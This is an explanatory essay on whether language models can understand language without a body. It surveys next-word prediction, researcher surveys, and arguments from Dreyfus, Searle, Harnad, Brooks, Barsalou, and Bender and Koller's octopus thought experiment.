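# Language Models and the Claim That Understanding Language Requires a Body

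## What text prediction is, and three claims about meaning

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to estimate which word comes next. These programs can now hold conversations, answer exam questions and write software, and their success has reopened an old dispute about where words get their meaning. For decades, many philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers held that meaning comes from a speaker's interactions with the world. A child, for example, learns "hot" near a stove and "give" by handing things over. The embodiment thesis is a stricter version of this view, which holds that understanding requires a body that perceives and acts in a world. If it is true, a machine that has only processed text may arrange words faultlessly without understanding any of them. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large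 language models*, illustrate the idea with the word "tickle", which people understand because they have bodies. A language model can use the word correctly but has never felt the sensation. The two sides disagree largely about how much of language resembles "tickle" in this respect.

### Predicting the next word

Given the unfinished sentence "She dropped the glass and it", a language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the next word. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

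| Next word | Probability | Loss if the text continues with this word |
|---|---|---|
| broke | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| shattered | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| bounced | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| sang | 0.00001 | 11.51 |

The remaining probability, about 0.23, is spread over all the other words. The loss is a penalty for surprise: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the text continues with "shattered". The loss is then −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The training program now adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, each by a tiny amount in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. If the adjustment lifts "shattered" to 0.30, the loss on that word falls to 1.20, and the other words together give up 0.05. Over a text of N words, training lowers the average

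L = −(1/N) Σ ln P(wordᵢ | word₁, …, wordᵢ₋₁).

Nobody has to label the training text, because it already contains the next words that the model learns to predict. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.

The training program compares predicted strings with actual strings, and nothing in this procedure refers to a glass or a floor. This suggests that the model learns only which words follow which. Early statistical models seemed to support that conclusion, since they did little more than count short runs of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) recounts the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 objection that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsensical but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order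 are ungrammatical, yet a statistical model could rate both as equally remote from English.

Today's models do much better on grammar. One test is whether a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner cite many such experiments as evidence that models track sentence structure. But grammar is about how words go together, so a sceptic can accept this evidence and still maintain that a model with perfect grammar doesn't know what a key is.

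However, the training procedure alone does not prove the sceptic's claim that models understand nothing. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. Natural selection shaped the eye through its effect on reproduction, but "it helps the animal reproduce" is a poor account of what an eye does. Similarly, predicting the next word with low loss might require abilities that the word "prediction" does not bring to mind. This undermines one argument that models understand nothing, but it is not evidence that they understand something.

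### Meaning, and what the sceptics claim

Form is the observable side of language, such as strings of letters or sounds. Meaning is what people use form to convey, but it has no neutral definition, which is partly why this debate is heated. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, as "Paris" picks out a city. Grounding is a connection between a symbol and the thing, property or event it stands for, and writers who stress grounding usually think of perception or action as establishing it. Others look for meaning mainly in conceptual role, the part an expression plays in inference and in relation to other expressions. The choice between these views matters for language models because the text they learn from contains many inferences but not the physical objects it describes.

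People who deny that language models understand language have meant at least three things. The constitutive claim is that meaning or understanding consists in a relation to the world, regardless of what a system can do. The learning claim is that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. The performance claim is that a system trained on text alone will fail observable tasks that require meaning.

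A person can hold one of these claims and reject another, though many arguments move from one to another as if they were the same. The philosopher John Searle imagined a program that performed perfectly in Chinese, and denied that it understood a word. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, by contrast, argued in 2020 that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Test results could count against their claim but not against Searle's. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) takes a position like Searle's, offering a "semi-formal proof" that language models cannot understand their own dialogues, however fluent and intelligent they seem. An engineer, on the other hand, might think that text alone provides far too little information for a machine to pass hard tests, but that a machine that passed them all would understand.

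Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that very large models pick up so many fine statistical correlations that they reach near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. The performance claim would then be false while the learning claim might still be true, which is the combination that gives experimenters the most trouble.

Experiments can test the performance claim directly by training a system on text and measuring how well it does a specified task. They can test the learning claim only once both sides agree on a measure of meaning. If knowing the meaning of "scarlet" includes judging that scarlet is closer to orange than to green, a text-trained system can be tested on that judgment. If it requires picking out scarlet things by sight, a system without a camera will fail regardless of its training, so the result is not evidence about what text contains. Experiments cannot refute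 the constitutive claim, because it concerns what deserves to be called understanding. But someone who grants that a machine performs perfectly cannot use that claim to predict that the machine will fail at anything.

### Why language became the test

The idea that conversation would expose a machine is much older than computers. Descartes wrote in the *Discourse on the Method* that one could conceive of a machine that utters words, but not of one that arranges them to answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test based on a similar idea. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to decide which is which. Turing chose typing to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. He also valued questions and answers because they can cover almost any subject, and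 his sample questions include poetry, addition and chess.

Turing's test thus did not require a body, but he was less sure that a machine could learn language without one. In a 1948 report, he wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive thing a machine might do, but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. By 1950, he was recommending that researchers try both starting with abstract activities such as chess and giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English as people teach a child.

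Later researchers had a more specific reason to consider language so important. Ordinary sentences leave most of what they convey unsaid, and readers fill the gap from what they know. In "The ladder would not fit in the shed because it was too long", "it" is the ladder. If "long" is replaced with "small", "it" is the shed. The grammar is identical in both sentences, so the reader has to know something about ladders, sheds and fitting. Since this happens with every topic people talk about, full command of language appears to draw on everything a person knows. This made language a convenient proxy for intelligence as a whole. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that the names of the standard tests, with phrases such as "general language understanding" and "commonsense reasoning", reflect the assumption that a high score requires humanlike understanding. They doubt this assumption, but for a long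 time it was shared by people who expected machines to succeed and people who expected them to fail.

Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test, according to Millière and Buckner. This is evidence about their performance in a format where sounding like a person helps them pass.

### What counts as a fair test

A result is evidence about what text can teach only if the system learned from text. The chatbots that most people use are poor test cases because developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a corpus that often contains trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on example prompts with good responses (instruction tuning), and after that on human rankings of its answers (human feedback).

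Insisting on base models alone would be wrong, because they fail for reasons that have little to do with meaning. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) gives an example from grammar. A base model's probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, yet the model appears unable to answer when asked directly whether a sentence is grammatical. A base model that answers a question badly may just be continuing the text in another plausible way. Researchers who want to know exactly what a model was trained on also often accept a weaker model. Futrell (2026), in *What can language models tell us about language?*, works with base models small enough to run on a laptop, with public training data where possible.

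After pretraining, instruction tuning adds more text of a special kind. Human feedback is harder to classify, since the people who rank the answers have bodies and know from experience that boiling water melts some plastics. But their rankings can pass on very little of that knowledge. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 100,000 choices carry at most about 12 kilobytes, while pretraining uses trillions of words. Feedback therefore more plausibly steers a model towards using what it already has than supplies a missing acquaintance with the world. Images and tools are different, because images are sensor data, and a search engine, a calculator or a program that the model can run returns facts from outside the training text.

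In this dispute, a text-only model is a language model trained on text and no images, sound, robot data or other sensor data. It can still be tuned on written examples and human rankings, although a strict defender of the learning claim may also want to see the base model's results. If a text-only model passes a test without tools, the result counts against the performance claim for that test, but a pass by a model trained on images does not, because the images might have made the difference. A failure by either kind of model is ambiguous, since the cause could be the model's size, its training method or the wording of the question.

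By this standard several famous systems drop out. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) presents a model that accepts images as well as text, and Google's first report on Gemini (2023) describes joint training on text, images, audio and video. The best-documented text-only models are ones whose weights the developers have released:

- Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) gives 15.6 trillion text tokens for the largest model. Meta's experiments with images attached separate components to the language model afterwards.
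- DeepSeek-V3 (2024) learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a good deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) started from its base model and added reinforcement learning, partly with automatic checks of whether an answer was correct or a program ran.
- OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) states that the training set was text-only.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) learned from about 36 trillion tokens. Its developers used a vision model to read the text out of scanned documents, so images played a part in preparing the data, though the model itself received only text.

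None of these systems is completely cut off from the world outside text. Checking a program by running it is a small contact with that world, and any training text that an image-trained model wrote could pass on what that model learned from pictures. Still, these are strong systems with no sensory input of their own, and the claims are about such systems. The label "LLM" alone doesn't show whether a 2026 model is one of them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), sometimes uses "LLM" for a language-only system and sometimes for any large model of the same family that also handles images or commands.

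### What researchers in the field believed

In May and June 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, put the question to people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two recent papers at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. The published results cover only those 327, about 5% of the researchers who met the condition. (Mitchell and Krakauer attach the headline figure to all 480.)

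Respondents marked their agreement on a four-point scale with no neutral midpoint. Among those who took a side, 51% agreed that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also had access to images or to sensor and actuator data. So in this sample, about a third of the field's active authors doubted that even a model with such data could understand language, which means the limits of text cannot have been their only objection.

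The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer by the definition they thought the community should use. Many complained, but only 3 to 5% rejected any of these questions as ill-posed. The 51% therefore mixes constitutive and learning claims in unknown proportions. Another item helps separate them a little, since only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. At least some respondents must have thought that models can learn from text what a text-only test cannot detect. That position is coherent, but it makes the matter harder to settle by experiment.

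Men were more likely than women to agree that text-only models could understand language (58% to 37%), and respondents in the United States were more likely to agree than those in Europe (61% to 31%). Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the society's members, so overall agreement might well have been below half if the sample had matched the society's geography. Few respondents were from Asia, so any correction would be a guess.

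Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) report a related survey in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked 303 people from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields which criteria of intelligence on a list current systems such as ChatGPT lack, and 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since the even split of 2022, and opinion may have moved that way. But the 2022 statement was about what a text-only model could ever do, while the later question was about existing products and was put to a different mix of people. Leaving the box unticked also does not necessarily mean that a respondent thought these systems understand language. On the same list, 47% did not tick embodiment as lacking, even though ChatGPT has no body.

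## The case that meaning requires a body and a situation

The researchers who doubted in 2022 that text could be enough had older arguments to draw on. Philosophers and psychologists had made most of these against symbolic AI, the main approach until the 1980s, in which researchers tried to give a computer knowledge by writing down facts and rules for combining them. Only some of these arguments also apply to language models, and they do not all support the same claim about meaning.

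### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of symbolic AI, illustrated its difficulties with a children's story in a lecture (Dreyfus, 1998). Janet wants to give Jack a kite for his birthday, but he already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite. A programmer could add the rule that people don't want two things of the same kind, but the rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a child who has too many marbles.

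One response is that the program only needs more facts. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat led Cyc, a project to encode the millions of facts that everyone knows but no encyclopedia mentions, for example that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of a 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) argued that Cyc would fail because common sense consists mostly of skills. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, while a grandmaster looks at the board and sees what to do. Dreyfus rejected the idea that the grandmaster still follows the rules unconsciously, comparing it to supposing that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

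Dreyfus raised the problem of relevance. Even if a programmer described each skill in a very large number of facts, the program would still need a way to tell which facts matter in which situation. A bettor who hears that a jockey's mother died yesterday sees immediately that this could affect the race. No programmer would have listed the effects of grief among the facts about horse racing, because grief can affect an endless number of other things too. To select the relevant facts, the program must recognise the situation, but it has to do that from facts as well, and selecting those requires a grasp of some broader situation, and so on without end. According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because they are always in a situation already, and their needs, purposes and bodies make some things stand out before anyone has stated a fact.

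Dreyfus thought that reading draws on the same bodily abilities as perception. In an example he took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a person can feel that a cloth is silk only by moving a hand over it in a certain way and having certain expectations. Lenat had used the sentences "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it" to show how much knowledge a reader needs, and asked what "it" would refer to if Mary smashed it, or pressed her nose up against it. Dreyfus replied that readers seem to settle such questions by imagining what they would feel and do in front of the window, rather than by consulting facts about dogs and glass.

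Defenders of Cyc had a good counterexample in Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and couldn't use her hands to read braille, yet she had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, a body that moved around in the world and long practice in dealing with people, all of which might be necessary for learning anything from a book. His answer is fair but limited, because her case shows that a person can do without much sensory experience but not whether a learner could do without all of it.

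Dreyfus's argument supports the learning claim and the performance claim. Lenat hoped for a system that could read books and answer questions about them, but Dreyfus expected it to fail even at that. A system without a feel for gift-giving, for instance, would not understand a story in which someone invents a new kind of gift. Dreyfus argued that there was no reason to think symbolic AI could ever succeed, though he did not claim to have proved it impossible.

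Language models avoid half of this argument, since nobody has to write down what the models know. Dreyfus had anticipated machines of this general kind. In 1992 he welcomed neural networks, which adjust their connections in response to examples, for the same reason. But he thought they would meet a different obstacle. Any finite set of examples can be extended to new cases in many ways, and a network would extend them as people do only if it shared enough human concerns and human structure. He thought this at least as unlikely as success with facts and rules. His forecast about how machines will generalise depends on how much a learner has to share with people, which he could not say. It also leaves open whether a machine could learn human ways of generalising from what people have written.

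### A room, and a robot with a room inside

Unlike Dreyfus, who expected the machines to fail, John Searle starts his argument from one that succeeds. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers were not in the text. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burned, such a program could report that he did not eat it. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) tested this claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* by imagining himself in the computer's place.

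John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and sending other symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he has no idea what the story is about. He is doing everything a computer running the same rules would do, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the story either, and that no machine understands merely because it runs a program.

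Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But a process inside a person can have properties that the person lacks, so it doesn't strictly follow that nothing in him understands Chinese. Searle thought it absurd to look for understanding there. He added that by the same reasoning his stomach, which can also be described as processing information, might count as understanding something. Readers who don't find this absurd have less reason to accept his conclusion.

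The reply that bears most directly on embodiment came from Yale. According to this reply, a computer would have genuine understanding if it sat inside a robot, with a television camera for eyes, and made the robot walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle first remarked that this concedes to him that thinking requires causal relations with the outside world in addition to the manipulation of symbols. Then he imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's arms and legs, but he knows neither of these things. He follows the same kind of rules as before and understands no more than he did.

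So Searle did not think that a body would be enough, nor did he argue that a machine needs one in the sense Dreyfus had in mind. He thought that understanding requires something with the causal powers of a brain, and he left open whether other materials could have them, just as Martians might think with different chemistry. His argument supports a constitutive claim about programs. If the argument works, a robot controlled by a program understands as little as a chatbot does. People who think that language models lack understanding because they lack bodies therefore cannot easily rely on his argument, since they need the robot reply to be at least partly right.

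The argument applies to language models in principle, because a person with enough patience could do a model's arithmetic by hand without knowing the language of the text. But it is a claim about what understanding is, so it implies nothing about how well the models perform.

### The dictionary that leads only to words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's point about symbols but was more hopeful about machines. In 1990, he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead to more unfamiliar symbols, and the learner would never find out what any of them means. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round. An adult might conceivably work out the meanings by using a language they already know and their knowledge of the world, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts. A learner with no first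 language would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic computer was in this position. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is how to give symbols a meaning that does not depend on a human interpreter.

Harnad's solution was to connect some words to perception and build the others from them. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises the steps. The senses first produce what he called iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the patterns that objects project onto the eye or ear. A learner can compare these to tell whether two things look the same. The learner then reduces the copies to the features that distinguish a category. The resulting categorical representations allow the learner to identify a new animal as a horse. A name attached to a categorical representation is a grounded symbol, though neither kind of representation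 is a symbol by itself.

Suppose a child has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, and someone tells the child that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The child has never seen a zebra, but now has a good chance of recognising one. Words alone have connected "zebra" to the world, because the words in its definition were already connected to it. Harnad thought the rest of a natural language could follow by the same kind of combination.

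His argument supports the constitutive claim about words and, for a first language, the learning claim. He was more tentative about performance. In work from the same period, he guessed that a machine might need robotic abilities, at least latent ones, even to keep up a written correspondence. Success at conversation would then be evidence of grounding, so he could take Turing's test seriously while agreeing with much of what Searle said.

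It is less obvious than it seems that the grounding problem applies to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's target also included neural networks. Harnad's solution even used neural networks, but to connect names with sensory input, which a network that receives only text does not do. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several writers have extended the grounding problem beyond symbols to other kinds of representation. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) raises the more basic objection that the problem is ill-posed because it starts with a finished system of symbols that must then be attached to the world. People never face that task because their symbols develop as they interact with things and with each other.

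Harnad and his collaborators later asked how many words a learner must ground before they can learn the rest from definitions. They treated a dictionary as a network in which each word links to the words it helps define. An invented six-word dictionary illustrates the method. As in the real studies, small grammatical words such as "a" and "not" do not count.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| animal | a creature |
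| creature | an animal |
| big | not small |
| small | not big |
| horse | a big animal |
| pony | a small horse |

No definition uses "pony", so removing it makes no other word harder to explain. After that, no remaining definition uses "horse", so it can go too. The four words left form the kernel, in which "animal" and "creature" define each other, as do "big" and "small". A learner who has grounded one word from each pair, such as "animal" and "big", can work out the other two, then "horse", then "pony". The smallest grounding set therefore has two words, and there are four such sets because either word in each pair will do.

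Real dictionaries shrink in a similar way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) gives "apple", "banana" and "tomato" as examples of words that appear in no other definition. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), the kernel was about 10% of a full-sized dictionary, and the smallest grounding sets were about 15% of the kernel, or roughly 1% of the dictionary. An earlier paper from the group, *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), estimated these sets at about half the kernel, which would be closer to 5% of the dictionary. Both papers found that a dictionary has a huge number of smallest grounding sets, so no particular list of words has to come from experience.

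These figures depend on a large simplification. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) points out that the earlier studies used only the first definition of each word, to avoid deciding which sense of a word was meant in a definition. Someone who knows only the first sense of "bank" or "run" would soon find sentences they couldn't understand in an ordinary book. Dictionary definitions are also approximate, and a learner who can reach a word through definitions may still misuse it.

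Taken at face value, the results help both sides. They suggest that people need to learn only a small part of their vocabulary from direct experience and could learn the rest through language. But by Harnad's standard, not even 1% of a text-only model's words are grounded. If the argument about the circular dictionary is sound, the model lacks the small set of grounded words that the others depend on for their meaning.

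Harnad has kept this position while admitting that the performance of language models surprised him. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with ChatGPT, he maintains that the system does not understand what it writes, and offers what he calls hunches about why it does so well. He suggests that language at a large scale has helpful regularities, or "benign biases". One is that the people who wrote the text had grounded words, so the patterns in their writing indirectly reflect the things they were writing about. Another is that definitions are circular, which ties the words of a language together so tightly that each one constrains many others. A third is that speaking and understanding mirror each other, since anyone who can understand a sentence can usually produce it. Harnad also suggests that enough sentences together may come to resemble the structure of what they describe, and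 that neural networks, like people, learn categories by making members look more like each other and less like non-members. A final hunch draws on a conjecture by Chomsky about the laws of thought.

These explanations came after the fact, and Harnad doesn't present them as tested, but they change what his argument implies. In 1990, someone could reasonably have expected to detect an ungrounded system by talking to it. If the text carries the effects of its writers' grounding, a system can talk like a grounded speaker without being one. The constitutive claim could still be true, but Harnad's guess about written correspondence becomes hard to defend.

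### Robots before language

At about the time Harnad posed his problem, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed abandoning symbols as the starting point for AI. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) set out the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. Building such a system requires connecting it to the world through sensors and motors. Brooks explicitly ruled out typed input and output because they are not physically grounded, so his hypothesis excludes chatbots.

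Brooks supported his argument with working robots. One of them, Herbert, wandered around the offices at MIT and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It had no central plan or model of the room, and the modules that produced its behaviour did not communicate with each other internally. One module steered the robot until it faced a can. The arm's modules detected only that the wheels had stopped, and then started the reach. The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. As a result, a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Brooks concluded that a robot can use the world as its own model, provided it senses the world often enough.

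Brooks extended his argument from soda cans to language by appealing to evolution. By his dates, insects appeared 450 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an organism can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive. He considered the opposite reading, that progress became fast once symbols had evolved and AI researchers could therefore start with symbols, but rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That comparison is evidence about how to build robots, but it does not show that a machine has to be good at moving about before it can be good at language. Nor does the order in which the two abilities evolved show that engineers must develop them in the same order.

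Brooks called the physical grounding hypothesis empirical, meaning that it should be judged on evidence, as should the symbol hypothesis it opposed. That commits him to a version of the performance claim, though he did not say which language tasks an ungrounded system would fail. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected in *Intelligence without Robots* that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and recommended operating systems and databases as real environments in which a program could act. If he is right, a program can be in a situation without having a body. For example, a program that deletes a file and then finds it missing is dealing with the consequences of its actions. Brooks has not been persuaded, and according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he recently republished a 2011 paper called "The Case for Embodied Intelligence".

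In 2020, the computer scientist Yonatan Bisk and colleagues applied a similar line of thought to language models in "Experience Grounds Language". They divided the experience a system can learn from into five "world scopes", each including the ones before it.

| World scope | What the system learns from |
|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | Limited, carefully prepared collections of text |
| 2. Internet | Text on the scale of the web |
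| 3. Perception | Text together with images, sound and other sensory data |
| 4. Embodiment | Its own actions and their physical consequences |
| 5. Social | Interaction with people |

The large language models of the time belonged to the second scope. Bisk and colleagues wrote that nobody can learn language from the radio, from a television or alone. These are the limits of the second, third and fourth scopes, respectively. So they did not think a body would be enough either, though their reason was quite different from Searle's. A robot that explored an empty house for years would still lack people to use language with.

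They illustrated the scopes by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. They thought a system that had read the web might have learned that oranges and baseballs both roll, but was unlikely to capture their texture, relative size or resistance to squeezing. Images would help with some of this. Only a system that had handled the objects could appreciate that an orange is like a baseball to hold and like a banana to peel and eat. This is a claim about both learning and performance. It is more useful than most because it identifies particular facts that text is supposed to leave out. It is also more cautious than the slogan about the radio, since "unlikely to capture" allows for degrees.

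### Simulation in the reader's head

In "Perceptual Symbol Systems" (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that concepts consist of stored traces of perception and action. His theory describes how the body could be involved in understanding even when a reader is sitting still. When someone uses a hammer, attention selects parts of the brain's activity, such as its response to the hammer's shape, the weight in the hand and the sound of the blow. Memory stores these traces, and thinking of a hammer later means partly reactivating them. Barsalou called the traces "perceptual symbols" and their reactivation "simulation."

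In the rival theory, the brain translates experience into amodal symbols, which, like the word "hammer", do not resemble what they stand for. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how this translation happens. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* discusses this difficulty alongside Harnad's. Barsalou's own theory has the most trouble with abstract words. He proposed that people understand "truth" partly by simulating a situation and comparing it with what they perceive, but it is harder to say which traces would give someone the meaning of "mortgage".

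If Barsalou is right, reading about an action should involve some of the same processes as performing it. Brain imaging provides evidence that it does. In 2004, Olaf Hauk and colleagues scanned people who were silently reading verbs such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated parts of the motor system that were close to or overlapped with those the participants used to move their tongues, fingers and feet.

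The best-known behavioural evidence came from an experiment that Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published in 2002. Participants read sentences and judged whether each one made sense. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Open the drawer", and others a movement away, such as "Close the drawer". Participants answered by moving a hand from a middle button to one nearer the body or one farther away. "Yes" was the near button for half of the experiment and the far button for the other half.

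Glenberg and Kaschak asked participants to judge whether sentences made sense. Participants responded faster when the movement described in the sentence was in the same direction as the hand movement needed to answer, even though direction was irrelevant to the judgment. The effect also appeared with sentences about abstract transfers, such as "Liz told you the story". It disappeared when participants could answer without moving a hand, which suggested that the cause was the movement and not the position of the buttons. Glenberg and Kaschak called this the action-sentence compatibility effect and took it as evidence that people understand sentences by simulating the actions in them.

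The effect became one of the most cited findings in the field, but later studies failed to reproduce it. In 2015, Megan Papesh reported that she could not find it in eight experiments, some of which used the original sentences. Her reanalysis of earlier studies suggested that many of those cited in its favour provided only weak evidence for it, or even evidence against it. Eighteen laboratories then jointly ran one version of the experiment after publicly registering their methods and analysis. Glenberg and Kaschak took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate, published in 2022, was essentially zero.

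The result on that version of the task was very clearly negative, and the effect is no longer reliable evidence for embodiment. Other findings have held up better. After reading that an eagle is in the sky, people recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread than if they are folded, and Rolf Zwaan and Diane Pecher replicated this kind of shape effect in 2012. The brain-imaging results also do not depend on how quickly people press a button. It remains plausible that people often simulate what they read about, but the influence on their movements is either much smaller than the original study suggested or limited to conditions that no one has identified.

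Even if the effect were perfectly reliable, simulation might accompany comprehension without contributing to it. A reader could first work out what "kick" means, and activity could then spread to the part of the brain that controls the leg. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza made this point in 2008 with the example of Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but did not use their salivary glands to recognise the sound. Reaction times and brain scans can show that two processes occur together. To find out whether comprehension needs simulation, researchers have to disrupt the simulation and see whether comprehension suffers.

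This evidence is mixed. In 2005, Friedemann Pulvermüller and colleagues found that stimulating the brain areas that control the arm or the leg with magnetic pulses changed how quickly people recognised words for arm and leg actions. So the motor system can at least influence how people process words, but a slight change in recognition speed is much less than a loss of meaning. Mahon and Caramazza pointed to patients with brain damage who can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name one and say what it is for. These patients learned about hammers before the damage, so their cases cannot show that the original learning required no body. People who have lacked an experience from birth are a better test of that, and the most studied case is blind people's knowledge of colour. Neither kind of evidence suggests that understanding a word always requires re-enacting the matching experience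 at the time.

Even if human comprehension requires simulation, that would be a fact about human brains, while the embodiment thesis is about any system that understands language. To extend the claim to machines, a defender has to show that no other process could produce understanding. Barsalou's own research makes this harder, at least for easy tasks. In 2004, he and Karen Olseth Solomon asked people whether various objects had certain parts. When the wrong answers were words unrelated to the object, response times depended mainly on how strongly the two words were associated. When the wrong answers were related words, as "monkey" is to "banana", association was no longer a reliable guide, and response times depended on perceptual properties such as the size of the part, as the simulation theory predicts. People seem to rely on associations between words until a question is too difficult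 to answer that way.

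## The argument that text alone teaches only form

The arguments for a body described so far began with symbolic programs, robots or human brains. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller began with the data that a language model learns from. Their argument grew out of a 2018 Twitter discussion, sometimes called the Semantics Megathread, which Julian Michael describes in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, they concluded that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They meant this to hold for any model and any quantity of text, although the models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-2, were tiny by current standards.

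### Meaning as a link to something outside language

Bender and Koller start from communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking. People may want to pass on information, get someone to do something or just be sociable. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents. E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, and M contains only the pairs in which the expression can be used to convey the intent. For example, M pairs "It's cold in here" with the intent of reporting the temperature, and also with the intent of getting someone to shut the window. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.

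"It's cold in here" keeps what linguists call its conventional or standing meaning whatever the speaker's intent. Bender and Koller give this meaning a separate relation, C ⊆ E × S, where S is the set of standing meanings. A speaker picks an expression whose standing meaning suits the intent. The listener works out the standing meaning, then guesses the intent from what they know about the speaker and the situation. Bender and Koller require only that standing meanings can be interpreted, for instance by checking whether a sentence is true of some situation, and they do not choose between theories of what standing meanings are. Both relations therefore connect language to something outside language.

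That "something" does not have to be physical. Intents can concern bank accounts, computer files or imaginary worlds, and Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs. Their argument is thus compatible with the embodiment thesis but claims a good deal less. It has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
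2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough signal for a learner to work out the relation.
4. A model trained only on expressions therefore does not learn meaning.

Few people would question the description of the training data, but the claim that expressions carry too little signal to teach meaning is much more disputed. Bender and Koller defend it mainly with thought experiments.

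### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus named O taps the cable. He is extremely intelligent and good at finding statistical patterns, but he knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, he can predict B's replies quite accurately. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

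O may do well as long as A makes small talk, because most of these messages serve to keep two lonely people company, and a reply like the ones B used to send is good enough. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what could be improved. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. At best, he has noticed that "rope" occurs in similar contexts to "nail", and "coconut" to "mango", so he sends the sort of praise that B usually sent in reply to such messages. A might be satisfied with this. If so, Bender and Koller argue, she alone has given his reply its meaning, because people readily attribute intentions to text in a language they know.

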